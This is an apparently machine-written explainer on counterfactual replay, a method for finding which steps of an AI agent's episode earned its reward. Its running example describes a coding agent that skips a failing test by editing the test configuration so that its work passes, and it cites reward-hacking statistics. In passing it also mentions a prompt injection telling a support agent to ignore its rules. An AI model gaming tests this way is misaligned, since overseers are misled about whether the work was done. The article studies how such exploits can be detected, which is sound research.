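# Counterfactual replay of agent actions: finding which steps an episode's reward depends on

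## What is counterfactual replay, and what problem does it address?

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding which of an AI agent's actions its reward depended on. An experimenter restores a finished attempt at a task to an earlier point, changes an action there, lets the attempt run to the end, and compares the reward with what the original action earns. If changing the action removes the reward, the reward depended on that action, at least given the steps before it. Researchers use the method to train and debug agents, and it might also show when an agent got its reward by cheating. Most of the work on language-model agents dates from 2026, and much of it consists of small studies.

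*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides an agent of this kind into a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and returns text, but does not act on its own. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It sends the model the task and a set of tools, such as running a command or editing a file. When the model's response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the history and queries the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. A step is one action together with the observation it brings back, and an episode is the complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated and disposable computer where a bad command does no damage outside.

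The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next actions, given the history so far. The model samples each action from those probabilities, so two episodes with the same starting point can diverge at the first step.

After the last step, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives the episode a numerical score, the reward. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a program. In the usual setup, as Gui describes it, the agent gets a public software repository as it stood before a bug fix, along with a description of the bug. It earns the reward by passing a set of withheld tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make the actions in high-reward episodes more likely.

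### One reward for many steps

A single number at the end says nothing about which steps earned it. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 of distributing "credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it, a phrase that Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, take as their starting point. The field calls this the credit-assignment problem. It gets harder as episodes get longer, and agents' episodes are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and gives these typical sizes (a token is a word or a piece of one):

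| Task | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), for comparison | 1 | 200–800 |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing bugs in real repositories (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Common training methods deal with this by spreading the reward evenly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, compares an episode's reward with the average over several episodes on the same task and applies the difference to every token the model wrote. In a failed episode, it therefore penalizes one wrong command at the third step as much as each of the dozens of sensible commands after it. This is crude but not wrong on average, because over enough episodes useless actions appear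 in failures as often as in successes and their credit cancels out. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* about simple methods that credit each action with all the reward that follows it. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, so the agent needs a great deal of experience to learn which actions mattered.

More experience does not help when the reward came from an exploit, which is one or more actions that earn reward without doing what the task's designers wanted. An exploit does raise the reward, so its credit does not cancel out. Training reinforces it just as it would a real solution, as Gui notes. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this nearly a tautology. More precise credit assignment would not solve the problem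 by itself, since crediting the exploit more precisely would only teach it faster. Someone has to find the step that earned the reward and then judge whether it was legitimate.

Exploits are common enough to worry about. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found them in 0% to 13.9% of episodes, depending on the model. But counting suspicious behaviour does not show whether it affected the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) found that agents retrieved existing solution material in 4.32% of coding episodes, and that 72.34% of those episodes succeeded, about 12 points above the overall rate. This correlation does not show whether the agent in any one of these episodes would have passed without the retrieved material.

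The easier alternative to replay is to read the transcript, or have another model read it, and name the step responsible. Published explanations of agent failures commonly rely on this method. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that reading a transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the outcome from something that merely occurs alongside it. They point to one well-known list of failure types that includes poor verification, although the list's creators report that poor verification is also frequent in successful episodes.

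*BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell from the task description, transcript and outcome if an agent had hacked the reward. The model was right 36.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Doing worse than chance suggests that the cues it relied on were misleading in this particular sample, so the figure probably does not carry over to other tasks or judges. The underlying problem does apply more widely, because a transcript records what the agent attempted but may not show how the grader works, and whether an attempt affected the reward depends on the grader.

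### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report for a small software library. One test in the library's test suite fails because of the bug. The grader runs the suite on the final state of the repository and gives reward 1 if no test fails, and 0 otherwise. The agent does the following:

1. It reads the issue.
2. It reads the tests.
3. It makes a partial fix.
4. It edits the test configuration so that the test runner skips the failing test.
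5. It runs the tests, and none fails.
6. It submits, and gets reward 1.

Someone who saw only the reward would think the bug was fixed. Reading the transcript would make them suspicious of step 4, but they couldn't be sure it affected the reward. The agent never ran the tests between steps 3 and 4, so the partial fix may already have been enough to pass, or the grader may use its own configuration and ignore the agent's.

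Replay settles both doubts. The experimenter restores the sandbox to its state just before step 4, with the partial fix in place and the configuration untouched, then omits step 4 and runs steps 5 and 6 exactly as the agent first took them. This is called fixed-tail replay. The test runner no longer skips the test, the test fails, and the reward is 0. So the partial fix was not enough, and the reward in this episode depended on the configuration edit. If the reward had stayed at 1, the edit would still have been improper, but the reward would not have depended on it.

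The experimenter can also leave out step 3, the honest part of the work, and keep step 4. The reward stays at 1 because the only test that could detect the bug never runs, so step 3 contributed nothing to the reward.

After removing step 4, the experimenter can also let the agent choose its own actions from there on, which is called a live continuation. The agent runs the tests, sees the failure, and may then finish the fix properly and earn a reward of 1, or it may go back and edit the configuration after all. Suppose six of ten such continuations end with reward 1. The agent then often reaches the reward when step 4 is removed, but step 4 may still have earned the reward in the original episode, and someone has to check how the agent reached it in each continuation. Because the agent's choices are random, the experimenter also needs several re-runs with the original action put back. The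 step effect is the difference between the two average rewards.

Some real graders would block this particular trick. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent using a harness that discards the agent's changes to any file the hidden tests touch before applying and running those tests. Changes to a configuration file outside that set could still remain in place. Thaman's benchmark classifies such changes as tampering, a category that also includes edits to verifiers and scoring scripts.

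### Where the method comes from

Chess players do something similar when they return to a key position after a game and work out where another move would have led. In machine learning, one precursor of the method deals with teams of agents that share a reward, which doesn't show what each agent contributed. An older solution, the difference reward, takes the team's reward and subtracts what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action while the others acted as before. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, identified two drawbacks: every agent needs a separate simulation, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, replaces the simulations with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict future reward from the whole team's actions. COMA compares the critic's prediction for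 the action an agent took with its average prediction over all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy, while holding the other agents' actions fixed. In small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA did better than other methods of its type. Counterfactual replay goes back to using simulations, but applies them to the steps of one episode instead of the members of a team, so each step needs its own simulation and it is again often unclear what the default action should be.

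Mesnard and colleagues wanted to separate skill from luck. They imagine a child who plays soccer badly but wins because she has a very strong partner. Ordinary training would make all her clumsy moves more likely because she won. Their method learns to extract information available only in hindsight, such as how good the partner was, and uses it to correct the estimate of expected reward. This information must not reveal anything about the agent's own action, or the estimate may become biased. The method needs neither a model of the environment nor a return to an earlier point in the episode. Mesnard and colleagues also distinguish what *would have happened* with the original episode's luck from what *would happen* on average over new luck, a distinction the name "counterfactual replay" obscures. A live continuation with fresh random draws addresses the second question.

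The word "replay" comes from software debugging, where a bug that appears in one run may not appear in the next. *Execution replay and debugging*, by Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, describes two phases: record a trace of the program's execution, then use the trace to control a second execution. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe rr, a tool they built to debug programs such as the Firefox browser. It records everything that could vary between runs, mainly the results of operating system calls and the timing of interruptions, and feeds these back so that the program's memory matches the original almost exactly. During replay, rr supplies the recorded results of file operations instead of performing them. This works for repeating the same run but not after a changed action, because the recording has no results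 for commands that the original run did not include, and the environment has to compute them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) draws on all of this work. Shah's open-source tool keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, resamples that step from the same policy, and runs the agent forward many times to see how the outcomes change.

### What changed with language-model agents

COMA's critic can output a value for every available action because a StarCraft unit has only a short list of actions. An agent that writes shell commands has no such list, so the experimenter must write or generate the alternative, called the reference action. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this easier by using a question-answering agent with only four kinds of action: search, read a passage, verify a claim, and give the final answer. They restore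 the state of the tools at a saved point in two copies, execute the agent's own action in one and a feasible alternative in the other, and let the same agent finish both. The procedure that picks the alternative uses only information from before the decision, which excludes the action the agent chose.

Reinforcement learning has long used random policies, but they prevent the exact repetition that debuggers rely on. Shah points out that the outputs of commercially hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the servers round numbers and batch requests. The experimenter can reuse recorded responses up to the changed step, but in a live continuation everything after that step is sampled again.

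The environment is also now a whole computer. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) observes that some methods for assigning credit within written reasoning, such as VinePPO, assume that feeding the partial text back to the model restores the situation. For an agent with a computer, the text is only part of the situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list its parts as the state of the environment, the state of running processes (including open files and the position of random-number generators) and the history that the agent sees.

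An experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026) shows how much a partial restoration can lose. The experimenters paused an agent partway through repairing a service that depended on a database, then had new agents take over, each with a budget of 200,000 tokens. None of the five agents that started from scratch completed the repair, nor did any of the five that started from the saved code changes, which did not include the database. Four of the five that started from a snapshot of the full machine succeeded. The fifth also had the database but declared the job finished with one update still to apply. If someone had replayed steps of this task from the code changes alone, every re-run would probably have failed regardless of which action was altered, so no step would have seemed to matter.

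## What does a change in reward after a changed step measure?

In the invented example, the experimenter compared two average rewards from the same point in an episode. Their difference is the step effect:

**step effect = E[R | original action, restored state] − E[R | reference action, same state]**

R is the reward, and E[…] is its average over everything that could happen next. Suppose a coding agent edited the test configuration at step 4. The experimenter restores the sandbox to the moment before that step and starts 32 live continuations. The harness repeats the edit in 16 of them and, in the other 16, reopens the half-fixed source file as a harmless reference action. The reward is earned in 15 of the 16 runs with the edit and 4 of the 16 with the reference action. In the one run with the edit that fails, the agent notices the skipped test, undoes the edit and then doesn't finish the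 fix. The estimated step effect is the difference in average reward, 15/16 − 4/16, or about 0.69.

With this agent and this grader, the edit raised the chance of reward by about 69 percentage points compared with reopening a file. A different agent, grader or comparison action can change that number a lot.

### What the number depends on

The step effect depends on the reference action. Instead of always reopening the file, the experimenter could draw the replacement from the agent's own policy. If that policy chooses the configuration edit three times in four and reopens the file otherwise, the average reward under the reference is 0.75 × 15/16 + 0.25 × 4/16 = 0.77, and the step effect shrinks to 0.17. The edit works as well as before, but it is now compared with a reference that is usually the same edit. An agent that always made the edit would show no effect, which is a problem if the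 purpose is to catch exploits.

Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the reference during training. They also list a uniformly random action, which measures contribution relative to random behaviour, and a fixed policy, which measures improvement over that policy. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) averages over four alternatives sampled at each point, so the result is relative to those four, not to everything the agent could have done. Deleting, altering and moving an action also amount to different references.

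In training, the choice of reference also must not depend on the action the agent took, a rule that Meng and colleagues follow. Policy-gradient training multiplies each action's credit by the direction that makes the action more likely. These directions average to zero over the policy's choices because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so subtracting the same number from every action's credit leaves the average update unchanged. A number that varies with the action does not cancel. For example, an experimenter who always compared bad actions with even worse ones would give the bad actions positive credit and train the agent to repeat them.

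The step effect also depends on the continuation policy. If a much stronger model took over after the changed step, it might finish the bug fix in 15 of the 16 runs without the edit, the same number as with it. The step effect would then be zero, even though the edit and the grader had not changed. For this reason, Meng and colleagues freeze the agent that finishes both branches and treat the resulting credit as relative to that agent.

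A different grader could reverse the sign of the edit's step effect. Suppose the grader ignores the agent's test configuration and uses its own. The edit still hides the failing test from the agent, so in most control runs the agent submits half a fix and fails. Without the edit, the agent sometimes sees the failure and repairs it, so the edit's step effect is now negative.

Whether a changed step can alter the reward also depends on how finely the grader scores. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 episodes in which an agent had to find the files that needed changing. A changed step could alter the score in only 73.2% of the tasks when the reward was all-or-nothing, but in 98.6% when the reward was the fraction of correct files found.

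Finally, the change in reward can reflect luck. The two branches can each get fresh random draws, or they can share the same fresh draws, a technique called common random numbers. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulator in which eight agents fight a randomly spreading fire. It saves the state of the random-number generator along with the state of the fire. Moghaddasi replayed one step from each of 32 saved states, with and without an agent's suppression. The variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger with independent draws than with shared ones. Suppression can never increase burning in this simulator, yet 46.9% of the measurements were negative with independent draws, compared with none with shared draws.

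Using the same fresh random draws in both branches reduces noise without changing the long-run average difference in reward, provided the draws in each branch still follow the correct distribution. Reusing the original episode's draws changes what is measured, from the average effect of changing the step to the effect under the draws that occurred in that episode.

Two papers that both report "credit" for a step may have measured different things. In a survey of credit assignment, Chenchen Zhang therefore proposes that every paper fill in a "CA-ID Card" with its unit of action, reference, contents of the restored state, continuation policy, grader and treatment of noise.

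### Why run the original action again?

Running the original action again is useful even though the recorded episode already has a reward. That reward is a single draw, and the experimenter often picked the episode because the reward was unusually high or low.

In a small environment from Li and colleagues, the agent's first action selects one of two branches. The last action determines the reward on the "skill" branch, while a fair coin determines it on the "luck" branch. If an episode on the luck branch wins, its recorded reward is 1, but re-runs with a different last action average 0.5. Comparing the two makes the last action appear to be worth 0.5. Re-runs with the *original* last action also average 0.5, so comparing the two sets of re-runs gives the correct difference of zero.

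These re-runs are the original-action control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same design under the name "paired placebo".

The control matters just as much for failures. Haiyue Zhang searched 30 failed episodes from ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, for replacement actions that would make them succeed. Each episode had four candidate steps. At the one where the model had been least confident, the chosen replacement raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over re-runs of the original action (interval 0.6 to 20.6). A comparison with the recorded reward of 0 would have credited the replacement with every success in its re-runs, including those the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

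In the running example, the shortcut gives 1 − 4/16 = 0.75 instead of 0.69. The error is small because the reward was nearly certain once the agent had made the edit, but we can't know that before running the control.

The control also goes through the same restoring and restarting as the other branch, which makes the comparison fair within the restored copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for a separate comparison between restored runs and the live one, because restored copies can agree with one another and still differ from the original episode.

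### Three meanings of "what if the agent had not done that?"

He and colleagues separate three experiments that people often describe in the same words.

One method is to change a step and rerun the whole task from the beginning, for example with configuration edits forbidden. This measures how the rule affects the agent on this task in general. It does not preserve the situation at step 4, because the agent may write a complete fix at step 3 of the new run and have no reason to cheat. A high success rate after restarting would therefore not show that the partial fix in the recorded episode was enough. According to He and colleagues, most ablation studies of agents restart the task but describe their results in counterfactual language.

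Another experiment, which produced the 0.69, keeps the realized history and changes one step. The agent has read the same files and made the same partial fix, and only what follows the changed step is sampled again. The result is an average over what could have happened from that situation.

The most demanding version also keeps the random draws the same, to test whether the same episode would have earned the reward without the edit. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compare it to a malpractice case, where a court wants to know whether this patient would have lived without the error, not how such patients do on average.

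The Gumbel-max trick separates the luck in choosing an action from the actions' probabilities. For each possible action, the experimenter draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, converts it into noise, *g* = −log(−log *u*), and adds the noise to the logarithm of the action's probability. Taking the action with the highest total selects each action with exactly its assigned probability. The experimenter can then keep the luck fixed by reusing the same noise when the probabilities change.

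Here is an invented example for one decision after step 4. The noise is the same in both situations, and only the probabilities differ:

| Next action | Noise | Probability with the edit | Total | Probability without the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Submit | 1.5 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Edit the code | 0.4 | 0.10 | −1.90 | 0.10 | −1.90 |

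Given the same random noise, the agent submits if the edit is made and runs the tests if it is not. If nobody recorded the noise, the experimenter can draw many samples of it, discard those that would not have produced the observed action, and use the rest.

Oberst and Sontag prove that this device has a sensible property, which they call counterfactual stability. The observed outcome can switch to another only if the change in action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They also show that no data can establish that the world works this way. Suppose outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and a different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Outcome 2 occurred. What would have happened under the other action?

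A simple mechanism lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random point lands. Since outcome 2 occurred, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the other action, the same point lands on outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, and on outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders produce the same probabilities in every possible experiment, but they imply different counterfactual outcomes for this event. Gumbel-max rules out outcome 3 because its probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same.

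A language model's random sampler is software, so its operator could in principle record the actual draws. But a step's credit would then depend on how a programmer happened to write the sampler, which is odd. Users of hosted models also usually lack access to the draws. He and colleagues therefore keep the original noise only for the changed step and the environment, and let the agent continue with fresh noise.

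Even perfectly recorded random draws become less useful as the two branches diverge, because the same noise no longer has a comparable effect when applied to different texts. In their simulations, Li and colleagues reuse a recorded draw wherever the counterfactual state matches the original and otherwise make a new one.

### When can the comparison be trusted?

Chenchen Zhang's survey contains two results on this point, one favourable to replay and one unfavourable to reading logs.

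Suppose both branches start from the same restored *effective state*, meaning everything that can influence what follows, whether or not it appears in the transcript. If both actions are possible there, and the branches share the continuation policy, stopping point, grader and rules for drawing noise, then the average difference in reward between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of the step effect under those declared choices. Errors in an unbiased estimate cancel over many repetitions, but an estimate from a handful of runs can still be far off.

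The condition about the state is the hardest to meet. If restoration always loses the same database or resets the same clock, the fault affects every pair. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train software-engineering agents, states that averaging more samples cannot in general remove such a systematic shift.

The unfavourable result is that text histories alone can leave even the *sign* of a step's effect undetermined. Imagine a large log of episodes in which the text before a certain step is always identical. A hidden setting is 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half. The agent's action always matches the setting, and the reward is always 1. The log shows two actions, both of which always succeed. The last two columns of this table are what it cannot show:

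| Hidden setting | Action taken | Reward earned | Reward the other action would earn in world A | Reward the other action would earn in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 would succeed under both hidden settings and action 0 under only one, so action 1 is better by ½ on average. In world B, action 0 is better by ½. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the text, the action and the reward can tell them apart, no matter how many episodes it has or how capable the model is. An experimenter could do so by restoring each hidden setting and trying both actions in it.

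He and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that logs can identify step effects without any intervention. The results are compatible because He and colleagues assume that the log contains everything the agent saw. Given the same history, the agent's next action then varies only because of the sampler, as if someone had assigned actions by lottery. In the two-world example, the action depends on a setting that the log omits. The same problem can arise for real agents when their harness shortens a long history, since the discarded text may have shaped the action. This never happened in the rollouts of He and colleagues.

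A harder problem for them was that the agent often made the same kind of choice when it chose again. They let it choose again several times at each of ten decision points in three episodes, and at five of the ten, it made the same kind of choice every time. A log contains no information about alternatives the agent never takes, so at such points the experimenter has to force a different action and execute it.

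A model that predicts rewards well can still misjudge the effect of a single action. Moghaddasi compared replay with four trained COMA-type critics, which estimate the value of every available action. The critics explained about 90% or more of the variance in the team's total reward, but their estimates of individual actions' effects were 9 to 42 times larger than replay measured. A step's effect is a small difference between two large quantities, so a modest error in either can be larger than the effect itself.

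### Total effects and direct effects

In a live continuation, the agent reacts to the changed step, so the step effect is a *total* effect. It includes every route from the step to the reward, even routes through the agent's later decisions. If reading the tests at step 2 prompted the configuration edit at step 4, step 2 has a positive total effect even though it changed no file.

That is often what the experimenter wants, and it finds effects that a search for reused text would miss. He and colleagues give the example of a search command that returns nothing. No later step can reuse its output, but the empty result may lead the agent to leave the right directory. A long file may fill the agent's history without changing the agent's actions.

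A total effect can understate how much the reward depends on an exploit. When the experimenter replaces the configuration edit, the agent may make the same edit one step later. Suppose a more persistent agent does this and earns the reward in 14 of 16 reference runs. The step effect is then 15/16 − 14/16, or 0.06, even though all 14 rewards still come from the exploit. The effect is small because the agent had other chances to use the exploit, so someone has to check how each reference run earned its reward.

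*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with sentences in a model's written reasoning, using repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is. An experimenter could do the same with actions by replacing the original action each time it reappears.

Fixed-tail replay comes closer to measuring a *direct* effect, the part that does not pass through the agent's later decisions. In the example, the recorded steps 5 and 6 earn 1 with the edit and 0 without it, so the difference is 1, compared with 0.69 for the live continuations. Neither figure is more correct. The fixed tail shows that the recorded path needed the edit, and the live runs also show that the agent could sometimes have reached the reward by another path.

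Replaying the later actions exactly as recorded can also fail because the changed step makes some of them impossible. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes steps from successful ALFWorld episodes and checks which later actions the agent can no longer execute. In one episode, without a visit to the countertop, the agent could not pick up the knife there, so it could not clean the knife or put it in its final place. The failure shows that the recorded path depended on the visit, but an agent free to choose new actions might have fetched a knife from somewhere else.

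Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a different direct effect, in which the experimenter keeps the state of the machine and changes only what the agent remembers. In the example, the configuration would remain changed, but the history would no longer mention the agent's edit. Any difference in behaviour would come from the agent's knowledge of what it had done. An agent with a clean history and a tampered machine may, however, be in a situation that never arises naturally. To measure the whole effect of the edit, the experimenter has to go back to before it happened.

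The same distinction exists inside a model's reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples the text from a given sentence onward to measure that sentence's influence on the final answer. It blocks the model's attention to the sentence to isolate its direct effect on each later sentence.

### The point-of-commitment rule

Shah's Causal Agent Replay compares the outcomes after re-drawing a step with the outcome of the observed run. Shah points out that re-drawing an early step also re-draws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step appears to matter whenever a pivotal step comes later.

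In the running example, the agent earns the reward 77% of the time when it chooses again at step 4. If steps 1 to 3 don't influence that choice, re-drawing any of them lowers the reward rate from the recorded 100% to 77%, because the agent then has to choose again at step 4. Re-drawing step 4 lowers the rate by the same amount, so the size of the drop can't identify step 4.

Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Deciding again can change the outcome up to that step, but not after it. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent checks the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and sends the customer a courteous reply. The rule is meant to pick out the decision rather than the payment, which only carries it out.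 In a synthetic three-step test where only the middle step mattered, the rule found that step.

Part of the difficulty comes from comparing the changed runs with the observed run. With an original-action control, the experimenter would execute the original step 1 and let the agent choose again from step 2. Those runs would also earn the reward 77% of the time, so step 1 would no longer appear to have an effect. The rule is still useful when an early step does influence a later one and the experimenter wants to find the last chance to intervene, but using it this way is a choice about which step to call the cause.

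The rule can also give a wrong or unstable answer. In the example, the agent still has a 1-in-16 chance of undoing the edit after step 4, so re-drawing step 5 lowers the reward rate from 100% to about 94%. With 50 re-runs per step, the interval for this small shift would probably include zero, and the rule would select step 4. With several hundred re-runs, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would wrongly select step 5, where the agent only ran the tests.

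False alarms also bias the rule toward later steps. When rewards remain noisy to the end, the 95% interval for a step with no effect excludes zero about one time in twenty. If 30 irrelevant steps follow the pivotal one and their errors are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, and the rule then picks the latest one instead of the pivotal step. A study by He and colleagues estimated 190 step effects, with eight re-runs from each point. Only 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, the rule would mostly select steps at random in such data.

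The rule also fails when an agent cheats by habit. If the agent makes the configuration edit every time it reaches step 4, drawing that step again changes nothing, so the rule selects an earlier step where the agent's choices still vary, or no step at all. Forcing a different action at step 4 would expose the edit.

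## In what ways can an action be removed, altered or reordered?

An experimenter who wants something else to happen at step 4 can arrange it in several ways, which answer different questions. Shah's Causal Agent Replay provides five operations. It can draw the action again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace the observation that came back, edit the history the agent sees, or let a different model continue from that step. Forcing an action covers both harmless substitutes and deliberate improvements, which are worth separating, and the tool has no operation for simply deleting an action. That makes seven edits:

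| Edit | Shah's operation | What stays as recorded | What a change in reward suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the action | None | The earlier steps, and usually the later actions | The recorded path needed the action |
| Substitute a harmless action | Force an action | The earlier steps and the step count | The action did more than use up a turn |
| Draw again from the same policy | Resample | The earlier steps | The outcome was still open at this decision |
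| Substitute a specific action | Force an action | The earlier steps | The original was better or worse than that action |
| Change the observation | Replace the observation | The action and its effect on the machine | Later choices depended on what the agent saw |
| Edit the history | Edit the context | The machine | Later choices depended on what the agent remembered |
| Change the model | Swap the policy | Everything before the switch | The outcome depends on which model continues |

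### Removing or replacing the action

Deleting an action differs from resampling it only when the later actions are replayed from the recording. If the experimenter deletes step 4 and then lets the agent choose, the agent faces the same history as before and samples a new action for step 4. An agent that favours the configuration edit will probably make it again. To get live continuations without the edit, the experimenter has to forbid it or replace it with something else.

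*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion to clean up bug fixes written by agents. It reapplies the agent's recorded file edits with some left out and runs the tests, without rerunning the agent. It first tries leaving out all the edits made between two test runs, then all the edits to one file, then single edits. It keeps a deletion if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. In one Linux kernel fix, the agent had changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing, but only three of those lines were needed, the same three that a human developer had changed. Across four agent harnesses working on kernel bugs, deletion shortened the patches by 17.9% to 32.9%.

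The language model Gemini 3 Flash also tried to shorten the patches, with the tests available to check its work. When given the transcripts, it removed 10.5% to 13.4% of their content, and between a quarter and nearly half of its attempts were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew. The systematic search was better than the model at identifying which edits mattered.

However, deletion identifies only the edits required to pass the tests. In the running example, this procedure would delete the partial fix and keep the configuration edit, leaving a patch containing only the exploit. Edits can also depend on one another, so one that looks necessary may become removable after another is deleted. Mathai and colleagues can repeat the search until deleting any one remaining edit would make the tests fail, but a single pass gave the same patch in 96.4% of the episodes they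 compared.

Replacing an action with a harmless one keeps the number of steps the same, which matters if the agent has a step limit. In the earlier calculation, the substitute was reopening the half-fixed source file. That isn't perfectly neutral, since seeing the file again may remind the agent to finish the fix. A command that does nothing adds less information, but the agent would rarely run one and may react to the oddity.

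Shah calls a fresh draw from the same policy the "null intervention" because it changes only the random sampling. As the previous section showed, it gives little or no credit to an exploit the agent usually commits. One remedy is to discard draws that repeat the original action. Macar and colleagues do this for sentences in a model's reasoning, keeping only replacements that differ enough in meaning. In the running example, if the agent makes the configuration edit three times in four, it takes about four draws to get one usable alternative. If the agent always reopens the file when it doesn't make the edit, the step effect returns to 0.69.

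Supplying a particular action allows a more specific comparison. If the experimenter replaces the configuration edit with the rest of the proper fix, nearly every run earns the reward, and the step effect is about zero or slightly negative. This shows that an honest route to the reward was available at step 4, but not that the original episode would have earned the reward without the exploit.

### Changing what the agent sees or remembers

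The experimenter can also leave the action alone and change the observation it returns. At step 5, for instance, the harness could tell the agent that a test failed when none did. If the agent goes back to finish the fix, its decision to submit depended on the test report. This method needs a live continuation, because with a fixed tail the harness executes the same later actions whatever the agent sees. A changed observation then cannot affect the reward unless the grader also reads it.

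In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) changed observations by deleting passages from search results. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times, and each search shows it ten passages. For each passage the agent had read in episodes from a sample of 1,000 questions, they kept the logged history up to that point, deleted the passage and let the agent continue. This produced 23,322 comparisons.

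One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That passage alone was not enough to answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages bridge evidence and wanted to know how common they are.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored each deletion by combining its effects on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The median effect on each of the three was zero. By the combined score, 36.8% of passages helped the agent, and nearly all of these were useless to a model that read them in isolation. Few passages could have helped both, because only 3.3% of all passages helped the isolated reader. The researchers calculate that the share of bridge passages, which helped only the agent, is almost exactly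 what they would expect if the two kinds of usefulness were unrelated.

The 36.8% may also be too high, because each comparison is with the recorded episode and the experiment has no original-action control. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and acknowledge that some randomness remains, but expect it not to matter over so many observations. That is reasonable for an average, where random errors cancel, but not for a count of passages above a threshold. A passage that had no effect is counted as helpful if its re-run happens to go worse, and a lucky re-run for another passage doesn't remove it from the count. On average, the answers were slightly better after a deletion, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Helpful and harmful passages may balance out, or much of the variation may be noise. Re-runs with all ten passages in place would help to tell which.

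Editing the history goes further, because the experimenter can rewrite anything the agent remembers while leaving the machine as it is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit, which in the running example would look like this:

- Repairing the history: the configuration edit disappears from the agent's memory.
- Changing the source: the same edit appears, but as something the user or an earlier agent did.
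- Inserting a placebo: filler of the same length takes the place of the original text.
- Injecting an error: the history contains a test failure that never happened.

Changing only the source of a claim can greatly affect how a model responds to it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Relabelling the claim raised the rate at which the model openly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

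The last edit in the table gives the rest of the episode to another model. It can test whether a better agent could still have rescued the episode, but the answer depends on the history that agent inherits. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through bug-fixing tasks, using a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol). The new model always received the edited files. In some runs it also received the full history, and in others none of it. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points:

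| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Switch with full history | Switch without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

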